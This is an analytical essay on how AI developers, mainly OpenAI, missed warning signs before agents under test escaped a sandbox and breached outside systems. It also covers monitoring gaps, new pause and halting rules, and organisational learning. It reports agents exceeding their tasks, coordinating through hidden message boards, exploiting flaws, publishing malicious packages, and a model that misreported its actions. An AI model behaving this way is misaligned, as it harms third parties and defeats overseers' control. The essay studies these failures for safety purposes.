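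An agent can do damage long before public release, so a review in the last week comes too late to prevent it. In training, the agent tries out actions on a huge number of tasks, and nobody reads most of what it does. In a test of hacking skill, it has to attack software with some safeguards off, so the test itself is dangerous. Once employees start using the agent, it may read internal messages and change the company's code.

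### Did written policies overlook internal use?

Written policies have covered the period before release since late 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published that October, advised companies to be ready to pause development as well as deployment if they lacked the right safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, adopted on 18 December 2023, limited both deployment and development by level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. METR (2025) compared companies' safety policies in March 2025 and found that the common elements included tests during training, before deployment and after deployment.

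OpenAI's strictest pre-release rules applied only to models with very dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the higher threshold, "Critical", also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

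OpenAI first gave a model the Critical rating in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, Astra, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The July prototype was not rated Critical, although it had exploited unknown flaws at two companies. For more than a year, OpenAI had a written rule about dangerous models in development but no model that triggered it, so staff got little practice applying it.

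eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI's own announcement was milder. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it needed a broader approach that builds on the current framework and goes beyond it.

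Outside evaluators also concentrated on release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that they have mostly tested models before deployment and through external interfaces. These tests show what a customer could do with a model, but not what the model can access inside the company or who monitors it there.

### METR's warning in January 2025

METR had argued a year and a half before the July incident that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. A thief could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model. METR also warned that an agent could pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. METR wanted AI developers to take precautions early, as laboratories that study dangerous pathogens do long before anybody uses the results.

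Using models in AI research adds to the danger. A model with hidden faults could pass them on to the models it helps build, and a few people could gain great power from a system outsiders don't know exists.

METR considered pre-release tests necessary but insufficient. It asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and not to develop models that their safeguards couldn't handle. It also asked for secure weights, better monitoring of internal use, published policies on internal risks and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

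Earlier testing alone would not have prevented the July intrusion, because the agents broke out during a test. METR's call for internal monitoring was more relevant, but METR gave no example of a model that had caused serious harm inside a company. A safety team in early 2025 could therefore reasonably have prioritized dangers it had already seen.

### What OpenAI monitored

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can use software to scan it for signs of cheating or a planned break-in. OpenAI was already doing this before July, but according to its technical report, the monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents "rather than research workloads", which include training and testing.

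OpenAI had described the focus differently in its August announcement, eight days earlier. It said then that it had concentrated on internal deployments and on its leading runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In both accounts, OpenAI admits that some research work went unmonitored. The accounts differ on how much of the training it monitored, which matters because the agents' first message board appeared in training runs in May. OpenAI has not said whether its software was monitoring those runs.

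OpenAI gave a sensible reason for the choice, writing that it prioritized the work it considered riskiest, where a capable model could reach tools, sensitive systems and networks. Employees' coding agents fit that description, while research agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI expected to contain them.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Suppose a company spends a tenth of its computing budget for running models on staff coding and the rest on research. Monitoring only the coding would add 2% to the total, while monitoring everything would add 20%. A company that trusts its sandboxes could easily decide to save money by leaving the research unmonitored.

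OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if responders act on it, and on 27 June they investigated one and let the run continue.

The July tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its products. OpenAI later checked what some of them would have done.

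| Safeguard in OpenAI's products | What OpenAI found afterwards | Could a hacking test use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking | They would have flagged the agents' high-risk output | No, they would block the test itself |
| The system prompt and control software of its products | Attacks on off-limits infrastructure became over 100 times rarer | Perhaps, if the agent still tried its hardest at the permitted task |
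| A second model that reviews risky actions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked | Yes, if it blocked only actions outside the test |

OpenAI calls the experiments on the last two safeguards preliminary. It wanted to measure the models' full ability, which is a good reason to turn off the classifiers but a weaker reason to go without a reviewer that stops an agent from attacking the company's own servers. Software that monitors an agent's reasoning and alerts staff would not have changed the test results.

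### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI has since added a safety review before internal deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
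|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers and their systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigations afterwards |

Before staff can use a model outside isolated systems, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security limits. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, OpenAI tests the model further, reviews alerts from the period of staff use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

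It makes sense to review a model before staff start using it, because it then gains access to so much at once. But training and much of the testing happen before that review, so they need their own check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any leading run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI describes that standard as a long-term aim.

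OpenAI now monitors all use of its leading models during research. The monitoring helped on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a misconfigured service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that the software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI was detecting such behaviour much faster than in July, but it still seems to have missed its own standard for stopping the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and its systems now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

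OpenAI's own staff run these reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. GovAI recommends that developers also give independent evaluators much like the access employees have. The evaluators would continuously check how a company monitors its agents, what the agents may do and how well aligned the models are, and would report publicly at least every three months.

### The model OpenAI did not release

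A review before release can still stop a model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the launch on safety grounds. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. These tests measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). An agent that exceeds its task and then misreports what it did is especially hard to supervise.

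Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. The case is good evidence that a release review can stop a scheduled launch. It is weaker evidence about safety inside the company, because cancelling a release does not by itself limit what staff or research systems do with a model. Under the reviews that OpenAI described in November, poor test results could stop a model before staff began to use it.

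### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, includes duties that don't depend on a public release. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, applies to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. This looks narrower than SB 53, which gives such circumvention as one example of a risk from internal use. A prototype under test might not count as deployed. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over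 a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A company could therefore comply and still pay little attention to smaller break-ins.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also says that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several existing practices. The institute is working on voluntary guidance to help developers agree on better ones.

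### Is a model safer if it stays inside?

A company that can't make a model safe enough to sell could keep it for its own use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that people at both companies are debating this option for future models. More than two dozen sources described the debates. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

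Keeping a model internal removes one large danger, since criminals can't misuse a model they can't access. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to resist a policy of never releasing them. The July intrusion still supports its point, because no customers had access to the model that led the attack.

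Some people who favour keeping the strongest models inside the company suggest that companies could still sell products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. The strongest models might then never go through a full release review, even as agents did more of the companies' own work. Safety teams would need to be good at supervising internal use, where they have had less practice.

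## Are these failures competency traps or something else?

Several of the failures described so far look like competency traps, because experienced people handled something new in a familiar way. But a rushed or badly informed team can behave the same way, and it needs a different remedy. A team in a trap needs to practice a new procedure, while a team that forgot a known precaution needs to get better at what it already does.

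### Four tests

Levitt and March's definition implies four tests:

1. The old procedure had produced good results.
2. Staff used it because they were practised in it, not because it was cheaper or because a manager insisted.
3. A better procedure was available at the time.
4. Early results made the old procedure look better, because the team had too little practice with the new one.

A case has to pass all four tests to count as a competency trap. If it has a 70% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 24% chance of passing them all. A diagnosis can therefore seem plausible on each test and still probably be wrong.

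| Old procedure | 1. Had worked | 2. Used because of practice | 3. Better one available | 4. Early results favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a complete fix for prompt injection, as for SQL injection | Yes, against SQL injection | Probably | Yes, but it makes agents less useful | Yes, in standard tests |
| Treating prompts as ordinary settings (Lilli) | Unclear | No evidence | Yes | Unclear |
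| Concentrating on the theft of weights | Unclear | No evidence | No, only additions to it | Possibly |
| Giving agents the broad access that people and programs get | Yes, for people and programs | Partly | Usually | Probably |
| Treating agents' break-ins as part of a test, or as an ordinary intrusion (OpenAI) | Probably | Unclear | Partly | For two days |

No case clearly passes all four tests. The SQL comparison comes closest, but its "yes" on the first test is debatable because the old procedure succeeded against a different flaw. That success counts only if staff see defending against both flaws as the same job of keeping malicious input out, and David C's conversations suggest that many do. The "yes" on the fourth test is also weaker than it looks, because there is no public account of a team that compared a filter with a redesigned agent and kept the filter for its better early results.

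The second test is the difficult one for permissions. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara said nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful, which suggests that teams leave access broad for convenience. But narrowing an agent's access might be less disruptive if the team had done it often, so the inconvenience could come from lack of practice. If teams that have narrowed access many times still leave new agents with broad access, convenience is the better explanation.

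Guarding weights fails the third test. A developer that learns to detect distillation still has to prevent theft, so the new skill does not replace the old one. Success in guarding weights could still draw money away from detecting distillation, but nobody has published budgets that would show this.

OpenAI's case is hard to judge on the third test because stopping the run on 27 June required no new skill, but finding out why a model kept breaking out did. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company is only now adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident plan. On the fourth test, the rebuilt package server kept agents off the internet for less than two days. That may have reassured the people who restarted the tests, but a competency trap builds up over many successes.

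### Known precautions that nobody took

A simpler explanation for the Lilli breach is that nobody had applied established web security skills, whereas a team in a competency trap relies too much on its old skills. CodeWall's agent got in through an endpoint that required no login and a query that accepted unchecked field names, and web security teams have long known how to prevent both. This explanation would be even stronger if McKinsey's other software had these precautions, because the firm would then have known what to do and failed to do it for Lilli.

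Some failures at AI companies look similar. Kennedy (2026), in *Agentic containment escapes*, blames the summer's incidents on "fundamental failures in the setups of cybersecurity exercises" and reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all given models internet access by mistake. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a study of 18 incidents, report that in four hacking exercises at Anthropic, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Testing whether a sandbox can reach the internet is routine and requires no knowledge of AI.

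OpenAI's case includes lapses of this kind too. OpenAI says agents built their second message board with requests that needed no login. On 19 July they took control of a machine through a recent, publicly known flaw in its operating system. But they also used several previously unknown flaws, which timely patching could not have closed.

A lapse can also be a convenient explanation. In July, Anthropic blamed its incidents mainly on how the tests were set up and run, and less on the models' alignment. It relied partly on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. By September, Lemieux and Abouzeid report, Anthropic had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in its tests, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some of the prompts were misconfigured, but agents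 with correct instructions did the same things. Better setups would therefore have prevented some of the harm without removing the behaviour that caused it.

### Commercial pressure and too few staff

A company may know about a better procedure and decide that it would take too long. When two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026), which reprints part of the New York Times report, says that employees and outside researchers saw this as part of a pattern. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security said that OpenAI had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about strengthening its infrastructure, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

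AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. If OpenAI neglected security for that long, its problem was too little practice with established procedures, which is almost the opposite of a competency trap.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, came closer to describing a competency trap after resigning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as systems become more capable. Keeping a method because it has succeeded is only part of a competency trap. OpenAI would also have to lack the practice needed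 to get good results from a more cautious method, and Robinson's quoted remarks don't establish that. The company may have thought speed was worth the risk.

Deadlines would be a better explanation than lack of practice if staff let more suspicious runs continue in the weeks before a launch than at other times, because lack of practice should have much the same effect all year.

If staff shortages caused these failures, they should also cluster when fewer people are working. The three security alerts in OpenAI's account, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all fell on a weekend. If alerts were equally likely every day, that would happen about once in 43 times (2/7 × 2/7 × 2/7). Three dates are too few to rule out chance, and low weekend staffing can't explain everything. An internal team saw the message board around 26 May, a Tuesday, and that didn't lead to an adequate response either. Responders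 did begin stopping runs on 19 July, even though it was a Sunday.

OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment after the attack, so it presumably thought that work needed more people. The number of alerts each responder handled in June would be much better evidence of whether the teams were understaffed. If well-staffed shifts made the same decisions as understaffed ones, staffing was not the main problem.

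### Did the warning fail to arrive, or did staff misread it?

Barry Turner's *Man-made Disasters* (1978) argues that disasters have an incubation period, during which warning signs build up unnoticed or misunderstood because they don't fit what people believe about the danger. Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch added the idea of structural secrecy. Specialists divide up the work and summaries get shorter as they go up the hierarchy, so decision-makers may never see important information even though nobody is hiding it.

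Lemieux and Abouzeid treat the seven weeks between the first note on OpenAI's package server and the outage as an incubation period. They grade how well a theory fits at three levels, from lowest to highest: events follow the pattern the theory describes, the theory explains them at least as well as its rivals do, and some evidence distinguishes it from those rivals. They claim only the lowest level here. Their caution is right, because people who look back from a disaster nearly always find earlier signs, so almost every accident seems to have had an incubation period.

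In OpenAI's case, a sharper test is what people did once they had the facts. If the problem was communication, we would expect those who knew enough to have acted sensibly while others remained ignorant, but if it was misclassification, we would expect even those who knew enough to have chosen badly.

The on-call staff on 27 June knew that agents were passing messages and using the package server to reach other systems, and they advised letting the run continue. This suggests that they misclassified the behaviour. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, which suggests that communication failed. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) similarly finds that OpenAI resumed its tests before combining the signals into a single account of the incident.

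The June misjudgement may also be why leaders did not know in July, since responders who think they are looking at a test have little reason to alert them. The record of the 27 June alert could show whether responders marked it urgent and sent it to leaders who never read it, which would be a communication failure, or closed it as expected test behaviour, which would mean the misclassification came first. OpenAI has not published that record. On the present evidence, misclassification explains the June failure better and may explain part of the July one.

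The responders may also have understood what the agents were doing but misjudged what they could do next. OpenAI's president has said the company underestimated its models' hacking skills, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. The research firm Forrester argues that OpenAI treated the sandbox as reliable while pushing its models to defeat obstacles. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, so its staff had some reason to trust it.

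Hugging Face's experience suggests that familiarity with AI tests does not explain every failure. Hugging Face had no test of its own to which it could attribute the activity, yet its alerts also got too little priority. A poorly tuned alert system can therefore cause a team to miss a warning even if nobody misreads it.

Even if OpenAI's staff did misclassify the June activity, that alone would not pass the second and fourth tests for a competency trap.

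### Threat and hindsight

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that organisations become rigid under threat, as people take in less information, control moves to the top, and everyone falls back on what they know best. This would produce the same behaviour as a competency trap, but only in an emergency, whereas a trap should also appear in normal conditions.

The decision on 27 June doesn't fit threat rigidity, because the on-call staff apparently saw no emergency. The repair over the Independence Day weekend fits better, since responders were dealing with a compromised server and used a standard remedy. After 20 July, when OpenAI faced a much greater threat, it stopped training the model, locked away the weights and brought in outside researchers, none of which looks rigid. Drills could help separate the two explanations. If responders used the new procedure in a calm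 exercise but went back to the old one in a real emergency, threat would be the more likely cause.

Hindsight can make a reasonable decision look like a failure. In Baruch Fischhoff's experiments, published in 1975, people read about little-known historical events. Those who were told how an event ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Anyone who reads about OpenAI's June alert today could be biased in the same way. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces parts of the incident, notes that some of the agents' individual actions were not egregious and that the harm came from their combination. Hindsight would be a strong explanation if responders who didn't know the outcome also let the run continue, or if OpenAI had seen hundreds of similar alerts that led to nothing.

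Choosing cases because they went wrong can also make an old habit look like the cause of failures it didn't affect. Suppose 90 of 100 companies treat prompts as ordinary settings, the other 10 protect them carefully, and one company in ten in each group has a serious failure for unrelated reasons. Nine of the ten failures will then come from companies with the old habit. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that their incidents include no cases that went right, so they can't say how common such failures are or what conditions are necessary for them. The five cases in the table have the same limitation.

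### When novelty crowds out the basics

A team can also become so interested in what is new about agents that it neglects sound basic precautions, and it might even think of itself as unusually adaptable. If McKinsey had signed and monitored Lilli's prompts but left the endpoints open, CodeWall's agent could still have reached the chat messages.

Levitt and March warn of "paradigm peddling", in which theorists and advisers promote their favourite frameworks because experience is too ambiguous to prove them wrong. Forrester calls its AEGIS framework "the first and only framework" designed exclusively for security threats from agents. Much of its advice is older, such as removing unnecessary network access, limiting privileges, changing credentials and naming an owner for each incident. The advice is mostly good, but a company that thinks it needs a wholly new discipline may overlook staff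 who already know how to do much of it.

OpenAI's technical report says that least privilege (giving an account only the access it needs), isolation and strong authentication remain "as vital as ever". It also says that agents greatly increase an attacker's abilities without changing the basic rules of intrusion, and warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. This weakens any general claim that experience with ordinary software holds security teams back, since many of their old procedures are still right.

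Applying the basics to agents still takes new practice. An engineer can work out the least privilege a backup script needs by listing the commands in its code. For an agent, the engineer has to predict which actions an open-ended task will require. A team can be expert at the first job and not realise it is a beginner at the second, because both are called least privilege.

### An experiment that could help

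None of the evidence above comes from a controlled study that tested experienced and inexperienced teams on the same unfamiliar AI risk. Comparing veterans with newcomers at work would not isolate the effect of experience, because they also differ in age, employer and choice of specialism. Researchers would need to provide the experience themselves, to participants chosen at random.

Researchers could recruit programmers with no security background and divide them into small teams. For two days, half the teams would protect a website from malicious input, with quick feedback and frequent success. The other half would do unrelated security work, such as restoring backups, with equally good results. Every team would then defend an email agent against prompt injection for 20 rounds, choosing in each round whether to filter the input or limit what the agent may do. Scores would combine tasks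 completed and harm prevented. As in the worked example of the two review routines, limiting the agent would score worse than filtering at first, overtake it in the fifth round, and catch up in total score by the tenth.

If practice creates a trap, the teams trained on websites should choose limits less often and give up on them sooner. To test this mechanism, the researchers could require a random half of each group to use limits for the first ten rounds, then let them choose freely. If the website-trained teams then kept using limits, lack of practice had been holding them back. If they returned to filtering despite its lower scores, something else was responsible, such as attachment to the old method. The researchers could test the rival explanations similarly by giving some teams a tight deadline or fewer members, or by telling only one member a crucial fact.

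The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 60% of the other teams adopted limits but only 40% of the website-trained teams did, the researchers would need about 97 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With three people to a team, that means 582 participants, before adding any of the variations.

Two days of training is also a poor substitute for a career. A clear difference would show that practice can produce the trap, but finding none would be weak evidence about people with ten years' experience. A smaller study could use real professionals, giving incident responders and people who study model behaviour the facts known on 27 June, without the outcome, and asking each whether to stop the run. If most people in both groups let it continue, hindsight would be the better explanation. If only the responders did, their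 experience would be a more likely cause, though the two groups could still differ in other ways.

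## What helps a team revise its categories in time?

Several remedies can help a team notice that an old category no longer fits, whether it has missed this because of a competency trap, poor communication or lack of time. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from other industries, and all of them take people or money away from ordinary work.

### Questioning the goal

In a 1978 book, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people correct an error but keep the same goal, from double-loop learning, in which they also ask whether the goal is right. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets too cold but can't check whether its setting is right.

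OpenAI's repair of its package server on 5 and 6 July 2026 was single-loop learning. Responders wanted agents to download packages safely through a shared server, so they rebuilt it without the flaws they had found. Double-loop learning would have meant asking whether agents practising break-ins should reach such a server at all. OpenAI could have installed the packages in each sandbox before a test began, though some tests might then have lacked packages they needed.

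Argyris found that managers tend to avoid questions that could embarrass them or their colleagues, so telling staff to challenge assumptions is unlikely to achieve much. A rule about when to challenge them may work better. For example, before restarting a system after an incident, a team could require someone who did not work on the repair to argue for leaving it off. Doing this after every alert would be exhausting, but doing it before restarts might delay each one by a day. The evidence for double-loop learning comes largely from case studies and from organisations that Argyris advised, so nobody knows how much difference it makes.

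### Protected time and separate teams

A team needs practice with an unfamiliar method before it can judge the method fairly. In the worked example of the two review routines, the running loss never exceeded 7, less than the value of one ordinary review, but the team did not recover it until the tenth use. A manager could set aside ten reviews for the new routine and agree beforehand to judge it only on the last three. If the routine never improved, the team would lose 30 in total (ten reviews at 6 instead of 9). Fixing the length of the trial in advance keeps the team from giving up too early or carrying on indefinitely.

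A company can also give the unfamiliar method to a separate team. In 2004, Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman reported on 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation. Separate units that shared senior managers with the main business succeeded in more than 90% of their attempts. All 13 attempts by cross-functional or unsupported teams failed. However, companies may have given their most promising projects to separate units. Launching a product is also quite different from protecting a system.

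The main drawback of a separate team is that it learns while everyone else carries on as before. A security department could reduce this problem by having a few people practise narrowing one low-risk agent's permissions for some months, then moving them back to their old groups.

### Learning from failures

People usually investigate failures much more thoroughly than successes. When the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during a launch in 2002, NASA did little about it because the mission succeeded. The same problem destroyed Columbia the following year and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business.

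In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches by organisations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. Of these, 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, 70% of a lesson from failure would remain after three years, compared with 4% of a lesson from success.

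The statistical method may have produced part of this result. Madsen and Desai predicted each launch's outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* describes a test of this method on simulated histories of 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure and no learning. The method still often showed statistically significant learning. One reason is that each stretch between failures ends in a failure, when the count of successes is highest for that stretch. This makes successes look harmful and failures look protective.

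An analysis of liver transplants using a corrected method found little evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The critique did not include a reanalysis of the launch data, so Madsen and Desai may still be right, but the figures of 89% and 34% are too uncertain to plan around.

Teams can learn from other organisations' failures with much less harm than from their own. After OpenAI described how agents used its package server as a message board, any other developer could check whether its own agents could write to a shared server. Staff can easily skip such a check by deciding that their own system is different. Skipping it is harder if they have to write down what differs and why it matters. Both varied experience and written tools weakened overconfidence among the banks Zollo studied.

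### Confidential reports of near misses

In *Learning From Failed Attempts*, Morgan reports Madsen's suggestion to learn from smaller, less damaging mistakes. But people often hide small mistakes. The management researcher Amy Edmondson asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually answered 2–5%. When she asked what share were treated as blameworthy, they said 70–90%.

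Aviation has an established way to avoid this problem. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

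The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names and looks for hazards. NASA cannot punish the people who report. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person files a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

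Sharing reports helps most with events that any one company rarely sees. Suppose each company has a 10% chance per year of a particular kind of near miss with agents. One company would wait ten years on average to see it. If twenty companies share reports, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them sees it in the first year.

A reporting scheme like aviation's might have helped with the message board that an OpenAI team saw in late May, since a report would have given people outside the team a chance to recognise its importance. However, somebody has to read and combine the reports, and removing names makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. Companies may also worry about revealing research secrets. It is hard to say how many accidents the aviation scheme has prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons too. Voluntary reports also can't be used to measure how common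 a hazard is.

### Outside reviewers

Outsiders can question judgements that insiders have become used to or have an interest in defending. In 2026 METR questioned Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this speedup. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI.

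In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called exceeding two plausible. METR read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is this close to a threshold, the wording can determine whether people think the threshold has been crossed.

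METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, in which case the public report understated the acceleration. In a separate assessment, most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, although 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

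On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR may not have caused this change, since Anthropic had already written in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report is more direct evidence that outside review can change what a company publishes, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review.

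How much a reviewer can find depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. A reviewer in that position is unlikely to find a fault the company has missed. One commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic itself was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

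METR had much better access for its study of research speed, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help competitors speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. Outsiders can also share insiders' assumptions. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

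Review also takes time. METR published its findings twelve weeks after the August report and almost four months after the date of the models it covered. A team can use a review at that pace to correct a policy, but it is far too slow to stop an agent.

### OpenAI's new response rules

After the July intrusion, OpenAI adopted rules for deciding quickly what to do about a misbehaving model. Its August technical report describes the main ones, several of which OpenAI was still developing at the time.

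| Rule | What it requires | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Staff must escalate certain behaviour, such as trying to get past a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission | Security leaders might have heard about the message board on 27 June |
| Named decision rights | The response plan specifies who decides on pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and restarting | A named person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July |
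| Pausing when in doubt | After the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The run on 27 June would probably have stopped |
| Central halting | Responders can stop jobs by type of work, agent or test | Responders could have stopped the runs on 19 July faster once they decided to |

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central halting system. The system covers every research job in which a model produces output, and it stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. If the system fails, the models stop too.

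The decision takes much longer. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear the alert. An agent could therefore carry on for about an hour. A response within that time could have interrupted the July attack, which lasted for days, but not the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

The pause rule also depends on what OpenAI counts as a false alert. A team could clear an alert just by tracing it to a test, as responders did with the scanning on 27 June, so the rule should require staff to show that no agent crossed a boundary.

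So far the evidence for these rules comes from OpenAI, which wrote them, runs the monitors and reports the results. By its account of the September incident, detection was fast but the work continued well beyond the 30-minute limit.

### What a default of pausing changes

An invented example shows why the default matters. Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts in a year, two of them real. Within 30 minutes, staff can clear 80 of the 98 false alerts and confirm one of the real ones. That leaves 19 unresolved alerts, including the other real one. Each pause costs $20,000 and each missed break-in costs $2 million.

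| | Continue unless the alert proves real | Pause unless the alert proves false |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of pauses | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Missed break-ins | 1 | 0 |
| Total cost | $2.02 million | $400,000 |

The staff are equally skilled in both columns, and the whole difference comes from the 19 doubtful alerts. In general, if a doubtful alert has probability p of being real, a pause costs C and a missed break-in costs L, pausing is cheaper when

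p > C / L

Here p is 1/19, or about 5%, and C/L is 1%. Pausing would stop being worthwhile if each pause cost more than about $105,000. (The example assumes that a pause always comes in time.)

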